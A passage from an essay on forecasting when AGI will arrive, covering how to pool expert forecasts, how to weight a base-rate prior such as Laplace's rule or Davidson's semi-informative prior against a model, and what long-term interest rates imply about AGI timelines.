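These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so they make it look closer than the panel thinks it is. Multiplying the probabilities by 80% leaves about a 40% chance by 2050 and moves the median to around 2057. The dates also make the panel look more certain than it is, because the Institute takes the median answer at each percentile, which leaves out the disagreement between experts. If disagreement accounts for 51% of the variation here too, including it would stretch the middle half of the distribution from 2039–2065 to roughly 2036–2074.

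The first report from the panel's organisers said the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that this misdescribed the question, which asked panelists to estimate what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. A panelist can be sure that 23% of colleagues will choose the scenario without giving it a 23% chance. The Institute later corrected the wording.

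### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Suppose two experts have lognormal distributions with medians of 4 and 16 years, and log-time has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. Their 80% intervals don't overlap.

A linear pool, or mixture, averages the two experts' probabilities of arrival by each date. Quantile averaging instead takes the date at which each expert reaches a given probability, such as 10%, and averages those dates. Averaging them in log-time means taking their geometric mean.

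| Forecast | Median (years) | 80% interval (years) | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 4 | 2.1 to 7.6 | 8% | under 0.1% |
| Late expert | 16 | 8.4 to 30 | under 0.1% | 19% |
| Linear pool | 8 | 2.6 to 24 | 4% | 9% |
| Quantile average | 8 | 4.2 to 15 | 0.3% | 1% |

The law of total variance explains the gap. If $\mu_i$ is the logarithm of expert $i$'s median and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of log-time, the variance of the pool is the average variance within the forecasts plus the variance between their centres:

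$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln T) = \overline{\sigma_i^2} + \operatorname{Var}(\mu_i) = 0.25 + (\ln 2)^2 \approx 0.73.$$

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.85. In quantile averaging, expert $i$ reaches probability $p$ at log-time $\mu_i + \sigma_i z_p$, where $z_p$ is the matching point on the standard normal curve. The average over experts is $\bar\mu + \bar\sigma z_p$, so the standard deviation stays at 0.5. The difference in variance is 0.48, which is exactly the disagreement between the experts. (If the experts also had different values of $\sigma_i$, the variance of those values would add to the gap.)

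The linear pool fits Ord's reasoning, since it treats each expert as possibly right. Quantile averaging instead produces a compromise centred on year 8, which is outside both experts' 80% intervals. But for near-term risk, the linear pool barely changes when a low estimate gets lower. Adamczewski gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%, which average 5.5%. If the first expert drops to 0.1%, the average is still 5.05%. A linear pool's probability of AGI very soon therefore depends almost entirely on the expert who expects it soonest.

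Averaging dates without taking logarithms fails badly because a few people name extremely distant years. In the 2023 survey, the median wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski instead uses the median expert, which gives the same curve for medians of probabilities and medians of dates. This curve was always narrower than the one from averaging probabilities, and he has very low confidence that the median is the better choice.

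A linear pool also widens a forecast less when the experts' own distributions are already broad. In the example, the pool's standard deviation is 71% larger than each expert's. If both experts had the same medians but distributions as broad as Kokotajlo's, with a standard deviation of about 1.26, it would be only 14% larger. Ord's observation that experts already hold broad distributions therefore supports a broad forecast, but it also means that disagreement among them widens the forecast less.

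The 2023 survey allows a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from disagreement. For machines doing every task, the spread of the 50% dates implies a standard deviation between researchers of about 0.95 in log-time. The median answers for the 10% and 90% dates, 5 and 50 years, imply a standard deviation of about 0.90 within a typical forecast. Disagreement then makes up 53% of the variance, close to the 51% on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. A lognormal distribution with both sources of variance and a median of 20 years has an 80% interval of about 4 to 107 years. Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years is about as wide as this one for pooled AI researchers, although his median is earlier.

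### When each average has the right width

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) proves that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide when the experts differ. If each expert's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time, the pool's 80% intervals contain it more often. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed ways to narrow the pool, but forecasters have to fit the size of the correction to past outcomes, and there are no past outcomes for AGI.

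Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the two methods in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). Both give the same mean on the scale used for averaging, but the quantile average always has the smaller variance when experts differ. The quantile average also scored better on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, even where the linear pool was already overconfident. This is good evidence about quantities that economists forecast every quarter and then observe, but weaker evidence about an event that has never happened.

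With a large group of experts, both the quantile average and the linear pool can be too wide. Suppose each expert's median misses the true date, in log-time, by the sum of a shared error with variance $C$ and a personal error with variance $B$. The shared error might come from a war over Taiwan that nobody foresaw. Averaging over many experts cancels the personal errors but not the shared one, so a forecast centred on the group's average should have variance $C$. Each expert, if calibrated, states a variance of $C+B$. The quantile average has that same variance, and the linear pool adds the variance between the experts' medians, which is another $B$, for a total of $C+2B$. If $C$ and $B$ are equal, 80% intervals from the quantile average contain the true date 93% of the time, and those from the linear pool 97%.

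This result changes if experts are overconfident and state a variance $W$ smaller than $C+B$. The linear pool's variance, $W+B$, may then be too large, too small or just right. In the 2023 survey, $W$ and $B$ were roughly equal. In that case, the quantile average has the right width if the shared error has the same variance as the personal error, and the linear pool has the right width if the shared error has twice the variance of the personal error.

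Surveys can't show which of these is true, because a mistake that everyone makes produces no disagreement. This is a serious problem with using disagreement to set the width of the distribution, since disagreement directly measures only the errors that averaging removes.

### Borrowing a rule from particle physics

Physicists have a standard way to widen error bars when measurements conflict. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles and averages published measurements, first takes a weighted average $\bar x$ of the measurements $x_i$, whose stated errors are $\sigma_i$. It then computes

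$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - \bar x)^2}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N-1}}.$$

If $N$ independent measurements have accurate error bars, $\chi^2$ should be close to $N-1$ and $S$ close to 1. When $S$ is larger than 1, the group usually multiplies the error on the average by $S$, but it does not narrow the error when $S$ is smaller. The group reasons that if the measurements scatter too much and nobody knows which experiment is wrong, the reported errors may all be too small by the same factor.

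For the two experts with medians of 4 and 16 years, $\chi^2 = 2 \times 0.48/0.25 \approx 3.84$ and $S \approx 1.96$. Two well-calibrated experts with independent errors would be at least this far apart only 5% of the time, so at least one of them is probably overconfident. Multiplying the error on their average by $S$ widens the 80% interval from 5.1–12.6 years to 3.3–19 years.

The rule fails with a larger group. Suppose 50 experts have a median of 4 years and another 50 have a median of 16. The scale factor is still about 1.4, but the error on an average of 100 independent measurements is a tenth of the error on one, so the 80% interval becomes 7.3 to 8.7 years. That interval is only about 17 months wide, despite the experts' disagreement, and it covers a period when neither camp expects AGI.

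When laboratories repeat a physics measurement, the error of their average shrinks as more of them take part, provided their errors are independent. Averaging more expert opinions does not reduce an error that the experts share. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 339 members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent experts would.

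The ratio under the square root can still be used to test whether experts are overconfident. For a large group, it is about $B/W$, the variance between forecasts divided by the variance within them. The ratio is about 1.1 for the 2023 survey and 1.04 for the panel, so the physicists' rule would leave the error bars almost unchanged.

Calibrated experts who share some errors should disagree less than their stated uncertainty suggests, so a ratio of 1 is reassuring only if their errors are independent. With $W = C + B$, a ratio of 1 means that $C$ is zero, so no unforeseen war or breakthrough could make them all wrong in the same direction, which is hard to believe. Either the typical researcher's distribution is too narrow, or some of the apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different events. If the distributions are too narrow, Ord is right that forecasters should widen them,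 and Gneiting and Ranjan's result gives less reason to reject the linear pool.

### Different events, shared sources

Different definitions add to the disagreement. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that one common mistake is using the same words to forecast very different things. His mixture of three experts avoids this problem because Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all answered the same question. A forecaster who adds other people's views, or treats a market as one more expert, first has to convert those forecasts to the same milestone.

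Shared sources have the opposite effect, because they make experts agree more than their separate knowledge justifies. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and to engineers like him. Kokotajlo used Greenblatt's opinion in one of his own estimates in 2026. An updated mixture of Ord's three experts would therefore count some of Greenblatt's judgement twice, once through Cotra and once through Kokotajlo.

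Deference can also narrow a pool even when no one has learned anything new. If the experts with medians of 4 and 16 years each move halfway to their shared centre and keep their standard deviations of 0.5, their medians become 5.7 and 11.3, and the linear pool's 80% interval shrinks from 2.6–24 years to 3.6–18. If both instead adopt the original pool, their disagreement disappears, but each expert's 80% interval is now 2.6–24 years. An outsider who widened that forecast because the two used to disagree would be counting the same disagreement twice. To pool the experts properly, the outsider needs to know what they thought before they deferred.

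Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to his view before deference, to avoid what he calls deference cascades. In a comment on Ord's post, he reported that deferring to others made his distribution a bit wider. He agreed with the post's apparent thesis but thought deference made little difference to his own numbers, which were about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research and development within 2.5 years and 50% within 5.

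A lognormal distribution fitted to those figures is already broad, with a log standard deviation of 1.03 and an 80% interval of 1.3 to 19 years, so other people's disagreement would widen it less than it would a narrow forecast. The size of the change still depends on how much weight he gives their forecasts. Ignoring the difference in milestones, an equal mixture of his forecast and Ord's would have a median between 7 and 8 years. With 20% weight on Ord's, the median would be just under 6.

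A small shift therefore suggests that Greenblatt trusts his own judgement more than Ord's premise about peers would allow. He may have good reason to, since he works closely with AI systems. He may also have already absorbed much of what others think. He says his views come from talking to a wide range of people, which makes it hard for him to separate deference from the rest of his reasoning.

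## How much should a forecaster allow for errors in their own model?

Comparing expert forecasts can't reveal a mistake that all the experts share. To allow for such mistakes, a forecaster can estimate the chance $w$ that their own model is wrong, and decide separately what to believe if it is. The result is a mixture like the one in the first section, with weight $1-w$ on the model and $w$ on a base-rate prior. This prior uses only how long people have pursued a goal without reaching it and how often they reach comparable goals, so an error in the model's equations cannot affect it. A modest $w$ has little effect on the median, but it can add decades or centuries to the 90th percentile.

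### Why possible mistakes matter most at the extremes

The general argument comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They were discussing very unlikely catastrophes, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, they argue, that is only the chance of disaster *given that the report's argument is sound*. With $D$ for the disaster, $S$ for a sound argument and $F$ for a flawed one,

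$$P(D) = P(S)\,P(D \mid S) + P(F)\,P(D \mid F).$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total risk of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The correction is this large only because the original probability was tiny. Ord and colleagues note that it raises extremely low probabilities and lowers extremely high ones, but barely changes moderate ones. In an AGI forecast, it should therefore matter most for distant dates, by which AGI is almost certain to have arrived according to the model, and for any early dates with a modeled probability close to zero.

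One objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt never goes away. One reply is that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, because both are less likely to be flawed than either one alone. AGI forecasters can use a second model in the same way, but only if it doesn't share the first model's assumptions.

### Building a prior from 70 years of failure

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy shows how to build the prior. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI research as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what they should believe about its arrival.

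Davidson treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. To represent what the person believed at the start, he adds some imaginary trials: one success and $b$ failures. After $n$ real failures, the estimated chance of success next year is the one imaginary success divided by all the trials so far, real and imaginary, or $1/(b+n+1)$. The chance of failure is $(b+n)/(b+n+1)$. If next year also fails, $n$ goes up by one and the calculation repeats, so the chance of failing for $m$ years in a row is

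$$\frac{b+n}{b+n+1}\times\frac{b+n+1}{b+n+2}\times\cdots\times\frac{b+n+m-1}{b+n+m}=\frac{b+n}{b+n+m}.$$

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of AGI within $m$ years is therefore

$$\frac{m}{b+n+m}.$$

Laplace's rule of succession sets $b=1$. Counting 2026, AI research has gone 70 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a $10/81 \approx 12\%$ chance of AGI in the next ten years. With $b=0$, the formula becomes the rule of thumb that AI Futures Project offered for trends, and it gives a 50% chance that AGI will take at least another 70 years.

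Davidson thinks Laplace's rule is much too optimistic about new projects. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, even though the research would be the same. He also distrusts the idea that things tend to last about as much longer as they have already lasted. Someone who applied this to a month-old building would expect the building to come down in another month.

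His solution is to choose $b$ by looking at comparable projects. The chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, is $1/(b+1)$. He settles on about 1 in 300, which makes $b = 299$ and gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years of the start. The chance for the next ten years becomes

$$\frac{10}{299+70+10} \approx 2.6\%,$$

about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives. (Epoch AI's explainer puts the first-trial probability at 4%, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

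The figure of 1 in 300 is a judgement based on four loose comparisons:

- Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific and engineering fields achieved, in a median of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, his conservative reading is a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1 in 300.
- If history contains two earlier developments that transformed work and society as much as AGI would, the yearly chance should be below about 1 in 130.
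- Mathematicians solve a notable open conjecture with a yearly chance of about 1 in 170. Davidson has the best data here but considers the comparison the least relevant.
- Above about 1 in 100, the same method would predict too many breakthroughs in the other fields that are trying to build transformative technologies.

He would accept anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

The starting estimate also determines how much 70 years of failure should change a forecaster's mind. Under Laplace's rule, the estimated yearly chance of AGI has fallen from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. If it had started at 1 in 300, it would have fallen only to 1 in 370, because someone who always expected AGI to take centuries isn't surprised by 70 years without it. A very low forecast therefore has to rest mainly on the belief that AGI was always going to be extremely hard, and only slightly on the lack of success so far.

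For the same reason, the start date matters little when the forecast is based on 1 in 300. Davidson considers starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. With $n=26$, the ten-year chance rises from 12% to 27% under Laplace's rule, but from 2.6% to 3.0% when based on 1 in 300.

### Counting researchers or computing power

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960, with far better computers. Davidson tries two alternatives in his report for Open Philanthropy. The first treats each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as a trial. He calibrates it to give the same result as the calendar-year method if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year, the average for US research since 1930. His preferred estimate of its actual growth, based on the number of published papers, is about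 11% a year. At that rate trials happen more often, which makes AGI by 2036 about twice as likely as under the calendar-year method.

The other alternative counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. That amount has grown even faster, because computing has become cheaper and developers have spent more on it.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with the count starting in 2000 |
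|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for someone who knew in 2020 that it had not arrived. Davidson gave the three measures equal initial weight and set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. This produced the 8% mentioned earlier and a central estimate of 20% by 2100, with a low estimate of 5% and a high estimate of 35%.

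Davidson also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6%. This is the estimate that applies now. Laplace's rule gives 14% for the same 11 years, about three times the probability given by the prior Davidson recommends.

His assumptions about computing power are out of date. They start from GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train, and in his conservative case the largest training run would cost only $100 million by 2036, a figure AI companies have already passed. Growth has been faster than he assumed, so more trials have already failed. But if that growth continues, there will also be more trials in the next decade, so it isn't obvious whether an updated estimate would be higher or lower.

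### What a 20% chance of error does to a forecast

Take the example forecast from the first section, a lognormal with a median of 6 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 18. With 80% weight on it and 20% on Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI within $t$ years is

$$0.8\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/6)}{0.857}\right) + 0.2\,\frac{t}{71+t}.$$

At 7.5 years this is $0.8 \times 0.603 + 0.2 \times 0.096 \approx 50\%$, so the median moves from 6 years to about 7.5. This shift is the same number of years as Lifland's correction for unknown errors. At 73 years it is $0.8 \times 0.998 + 0.2 \times 0.507 \approx 90\%$, so the 90th percentile moves from 18 years to about 73. The 10th percentile moves only from 2 years to 2.2.

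| Chance that the model is wrong ($w$) | Median with Laplace's rule (years) | 90th percentile with Laplace's rule (years) | 90th percentile with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 22 | 23 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 29 | 42 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 73 | 369 |
| 30% | 8.7 | 142 | 738 |

The 90th percentile jumps between the 10% and 20% rows because only the prior contributes beyond the dates to which the model assigns probability. There, the chance of waiting more than $t$ years is about $w(b+n)/(b+n+t)$. If $w$ is 20%, this falls to 10% at the prior's median, which is 71 years under Laplace's rule and 369 with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. If $w$ is 10% or less, the prior alone can't keep this chance above 10%, so the 90th percentile stays much closer to the model's.

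Raising $w$ from 10% to 20% moves a forecaster's 90th percentile from 2055 to 2099, even though the forecaster has probably learned nothing about the 2090s. An 80% interval therefore describes a mixed forecast poorly, and readers also need to know $w$ and both original distributions.

The rest of the distribution changes as Ord and colleagues would predict. The chance of AGI within 6 years falls only from 50% to 42%, while the chance that it takes more than 54 years rises from 0.5% to 12%.

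Mixing can also raise the probability of early AGI. Someone whose model has a median of 16 years and a log-time standard deviation of 0.5 gives only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of AGI within two years. Putting 20% weight on Laplace's rule raises that chance to about 1 in 180.

The weight should also change as time passes. Davidson updates the weights on competing priors using the probability, under each one, that AGI would not have arrived yet. With equal weights in 1956 on first-trial probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the weights by 2020 would be about 7%, 36% and 56%. The same reasoning applies to a model and a prior. Six more years without AGI has a 50% chance under the example model and a 92% chance under Laplace's rule, so if that happens, $w$ should rise from 20% to 32%. After 18 years without AGI, it should be 67%.

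### Where could the weight come from?

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts: an adequate theory ($T$), an adequate model based on it ($M$) and correct calculations ($C$). If mistakes in the calculations are independent of the other two,

$$P(S) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

In an AGI forecast, the theory might be that computing power and research effort drive AI progress, the model would be the equations that turn those inputs into dates, and the calculations would be the code. A forecaster who gave these parts a 90%, 90% and 98% chance of being right would get a $w$ of about 21%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a critic can dispute each one separately.

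Error rates are easiest to find for calculations. Ord and colleagues estimate that hospitals get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers they cite from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. They also cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. That retraction rate is too low to use for $w$, because many flawed papers don't deserve retraction and an AGI forecast depends on theory that is much less settled.

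Their historical cases include failures of theory and models. Lord Kelvin, who did not know about radioactivity, calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

An AGI model could leave out something that speeds up progress, as the bomb's designers left out a reaction that added energy. Laplace's rule doesn't allow for this in the example, because it gives later dates than the model across almost its whole range. A forecaster who thinks errors could go either way can split $w$ equally between Laplace's rule and a lognormal with the same spread as the model but a median of 2 years. With 10% on each, the overall median stays at 6 years, the 80% interval becomes 1.7 to 28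 years, and the chance of AGI within a year doubles to about 4%.

Physicists have long underestimated their own errors. When they measure a constant again with better equipment, they can check whether the new value lies inside the old error bars. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, found that reported uncertainties were consistently too small. For 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, the later value fell outside the 98% interval, when this should have happened for only 2%. In seven smaller sets of estimates, that share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

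*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compared old and new measurements in three areas of particle and nuclear physics. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were off by more than two standard errors, where a normal distribution predicts 5%. About 5% were off by more than four, roughly 700 times as many as predicted. These figures already exclude values that were off by ten standard errors or more.

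These miss rates can give a rough value for $w$. Suppose a sound measurement misses by more than two standard errors 5% of the time and a broken one always does. Then a 15% miss rate means

$$0.05(1-w) + w = 0.15, \qquad w \approx 11\%,$$

and a 30% miss rate means a $w$ of about 26%. The same calculation gives 5% for Henrion and Fischhoff's particle properties and 12% for the median of their smaller sets. So a forecaster who puts the chance of a broken AGI model at 5% is claiming to be about as reliable as particle physicists are about particles, which already exist and which they can measure again.

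Shlyakhter recommended wider error bars. He assumed that the real standard error is the stated one multiplied by a random factor of at least 1, and used a parameter $u$ to describe how far above 1 the factor tends to be. At $u=0$ the errors follow a normal distribution, and larger values produce much fatter tails. Physical measurements fit $u \approx 1$, which widens a 95% range from 1.96 standard errors on each side to about 3.8.

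Projections of population and energy use fit $u \approx 3$. Shlyakhter compared United Nations population projections from 1973 with the 1985 results for 114 countries, and US energy projections from 1983, 1985 and 1987 with the results for 1990. The later energy projections were slightly more accurate, but their ranges were also narrower, so the forecasters were about as overconfident three years ahead as seven. The size of $u$ depends partly on Shlyakhter's decision to treat the forecasters' low and high figures, which they gave without probabilities, as 68% ranges.

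Applying his correction to log-time in the example forecast gives strange results. With $u = 1$, the 80% interval widens from 2–18 years to 0.9–42 years, and the chance of AGI within a year rises to about 12%. With $u = 3$, the interval runs from eight weeks to 230 years. Stretching a forecast evenly in both directions causes the same problem. The correction also assumes that someone whose 80% interval already spans a factor of nine is as overconfident as an energy forecaster with a narrow range.

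Wider error bars also make a forecast less useful for planning. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) discusses the disagreement over whether physicists should favour safety over precision when they state uncertainties.

Economic forecasters can often base their ranges on their own track record, because they forecast the same quantities repeatedly. The US Federal Reserve publishes ranges around its policymakers' projections for growth, unemployment and inflation, and bases the width of those ranges on how far forecasts missed over the previous 20 years. *Statistics of past errors as source of safety factors for current models* points out that such methods assume future errors will resemble past ones. There are no past AGI arrivals to check forecasts against, so an AGI forecaster would have to estimate $w$ from forecasts of earlier AI milestones.

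### Is the base-rate prior any good?

Davidson's 1 in 300 chance of AGI on the "first trial" is mostly shorthand for a 25% chance within a century, which makes sense even if no one can identify a first trial. That answers a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, who called the prior "useless" and doubted that anyone could identify a clear first trial, let alone use its probability to predict all the later ones. Davidson also tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. When both versions had the same 100-year probability, their yearly chances of AGI after 50 years were within about a factor of two of each other.

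The choice of reference class is harder to defend. Davidson finds first-trial probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 both plausible, but the first gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036 and the second gives 8.9%. One commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum post about his work, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that extend life faster than people age. Davidson had set his upper limit at 1 in 100 because of a similar worry, but he put little trust in the exact number.

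Even someone who knows nothing about AI has to decide what to count when forecasting AGI. Another comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested counting the people interested in AI timelines instead of the years. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them live within one doubling time of its arrival. With a doubling time of five years, a random member of the group should give AGI an even chance of arriving within five years, while Laplace's rule gives an even chance within 71 years.

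Laplace's rule also leaves out what AI can already do, which seems unreasonable in a forecast of AGI. It gives the same answer whether today's best systems play draughts or write software. Davidson admitted this weakness in 2021, but he thought then that it made the near-term probabilities too high, since the best systems were far from AGI.

He replies in the Open Philanthropy report that the prior is only a starting point, and that someone who begins at 5% should then ask whether the rest of the evidence supports a higher or lower number. He also says the method is less useful when people can measure how far a field has come and how fast it is moving. The AI Futures model is an attempt to measure both.

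This reply doesn't fully justify using the prior in a mixture. A starting point changes as evidence comes in, but the mixture uses the prior without updating it on anything people have learned about AI. That makes sense only if all of this evidence would be worthless if the model were wrong. A forecaster might think that the trend in task length could break, but that AI systems able to write software still put AGI closer than it was in 1990. They should then use a fallback that predicts earlier AGI than Laplace's rule does. One candidate is the slow lognormal from the first section, which has a median of 30 years. With the same 20% weight, it puts the mixture's 90th percentile at 35 years instead of 73.

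## What do long-term interest rates say about when AGI will arrive?

Investors are another possible source of forecasts, and unlike most experts they lose money when they are wrong. The interest rate on a 30-year government bond depends partly on what investors expect the 2050s to be like, because they won't be repaid until then. In *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that rates were far too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect all available information.) They called this "the best existing outside view evidence on AI timelines", but wanted forecasters to treat it as one model among several.

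The argument from long-term interest rates rules out some beliefs that investors might hold, but it doesn't give a date for AGI. Long-term rates have tended to fall when AI companies release new models, contrary to what most people would expect from the argument.

### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. It settles where the amount people want to lend matches the amount others want to borrow. If everyone expects to be ten times richer in a few years, they have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter much less to them then than it does now. If everyone expects to be dead in a few years, they have no reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

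Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption over the same period. $\rho$ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues use $\rho = 1\%$ and $\gamma = 1$. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% a year, a common benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. No real rate in their data was above 5%.

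The rule treats growth as certain. A simplified form of the equation that Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive allows for doubt:

$$r_h \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma\mu - \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\,h\,s^2.$$

This is the real yield on a loan of $h$ years. Investors expect long-run growth of $\mu$, with a standard deviation of $s$. The term $\delta$ is the yearly chance of an event after which payments are worthless, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want. This term is now separate from $\rho$, ordinary impatience.

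The last term is negative because people who are unsure about the future save as a precaution, which lowers interest rates. Its size grows with $h$ because an error about the growth rate compounds. With $\gamma = 2$, a standard deviation of one percentage point in the growth rate lowers the 30-year yield by 0.6 points, and a standard deviation of two points lowers it by 2.4.

This effect is much larger when explosive growth is one of the possibilities. If investors give even odds to growth of 2% and 30% a year for the next 30 years, they expect 16% on average, so the Ramsey rule would suggest a real rate of 17%. But averaging the price of a 30-year bond across the two cases gives a yield of only 5.3%. People who have become thousands of times richer hardly value the bond's payment, so nearly all of its price comes from the chance of ordinary growth. The price is therefore about half what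 it would be if ordinary growth were certain, which adds just 2.3 percentage points to the yield.

### Turning a yield into a probability

The same 2.3 points would come from even odds of extinction, which makes it possible to work backwards from a yield to a probability. Let $p$ be the chance that AGI makes payments worthless within $h$ years, and $y_0$ the real yield if there were no such chance. The bond's price falls by the fraction $p$, so

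$$1+y = \frac{1+y_0}{(1-p)^{1/h}}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $h = 30$, the factor $0.5^{-1/30}$ is about 1.023.

| Chance that payments become worthless before the bond matures | Added to the 10-year real yield (percentage points) | Added to the 30-year real yield (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 75% | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 25.9 | 8.0 |

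The calculation assumes that the investors who set the price believe $p$ and act on it, and that AGI does not change the value of a payment in any other way. It also requires knowing $y_0$, which nobody can observe.

If these assumptions held, we could use the yields on bonds of different lengths to work out how likely investors think AGI is to arrive by each date. The example forecast from the first section, with a median of 6 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 18 years, would add about 14 percentage points to the 10-year yield and 12 to the 30-year yield. Actual yields are far lower than that, so the investors who set them don't believe both that this forecast is right and that AGI will make money worthless.

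Investors could still believe the forecast without believing that AGI would always make bond payments worthless. If AGI had only a one-in-five chance of making the payments worthless, and otherwise left interest rates unchanged, the same forecast would add just 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield. An investor who gave AGI a 19% chance of arriving within 30 years, but was sure it would make the payments worthless, would accept the same yield. The yield depends on the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that it makes the payments worthless, so bond prices can't separate the two.

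Explosive growth might not make money worthless either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mostly means more of what people already buy, they soon have enough and an extra dollar loses its value. But people have a reason to keep saving if AI invents things they badly want and cannot buy today, such as treatments for ageing. Andrews and Farboodi list models in which rates could stay flat or fall as growth speeds up, including models with a growing variety of goods.

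### What has happened to yields

The most direct measure of long-term real rates comes from bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which the US Treasury calls TIPS. According to Chow and colleagues, the 30-year US real rate was below zero in March 2022, averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year bond of this type at a real rate of minus 2.4%.

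Rates have risen since then. In the Future of Life Institute interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, from around September 2025, Halperin said the 30-year rate had risen about a percentage point since the essay, which would put it at roughly 2.6%. A year later, MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reported that long-term Treasury yields were reaching multiyear highs.

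By the formula above, a one-point rise would mean a 26% chance that payments become worthless within 30 years. Halperin instead says the larger rise since 2020 and 2021 probably happened because central banks were fighting inflation. Maurice Obstfeld, an economist at the Peterson Institute, lists several forces that could push long-term real rates up, including productivity gains from AI, geopolitical tension, government deficits and deglobalisation. He sets these against ageing populations and demand for safe assets, which hold rates down.

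The rise extends beyond the United States. In Federal Reserve estimates reported by the data company Haver Analytics, the average neutral real rate across eleven advanced economies fell to about −0.3% after the 2008 financial crisis and has since recovered to roughly 1.2%. The neutral real rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down an economy. Its recovery across these countries makes purely American explanations less likely, but it doesn't count against AGI as an explanation, since the prospect of AGI would presumably discourage saving everywhere.

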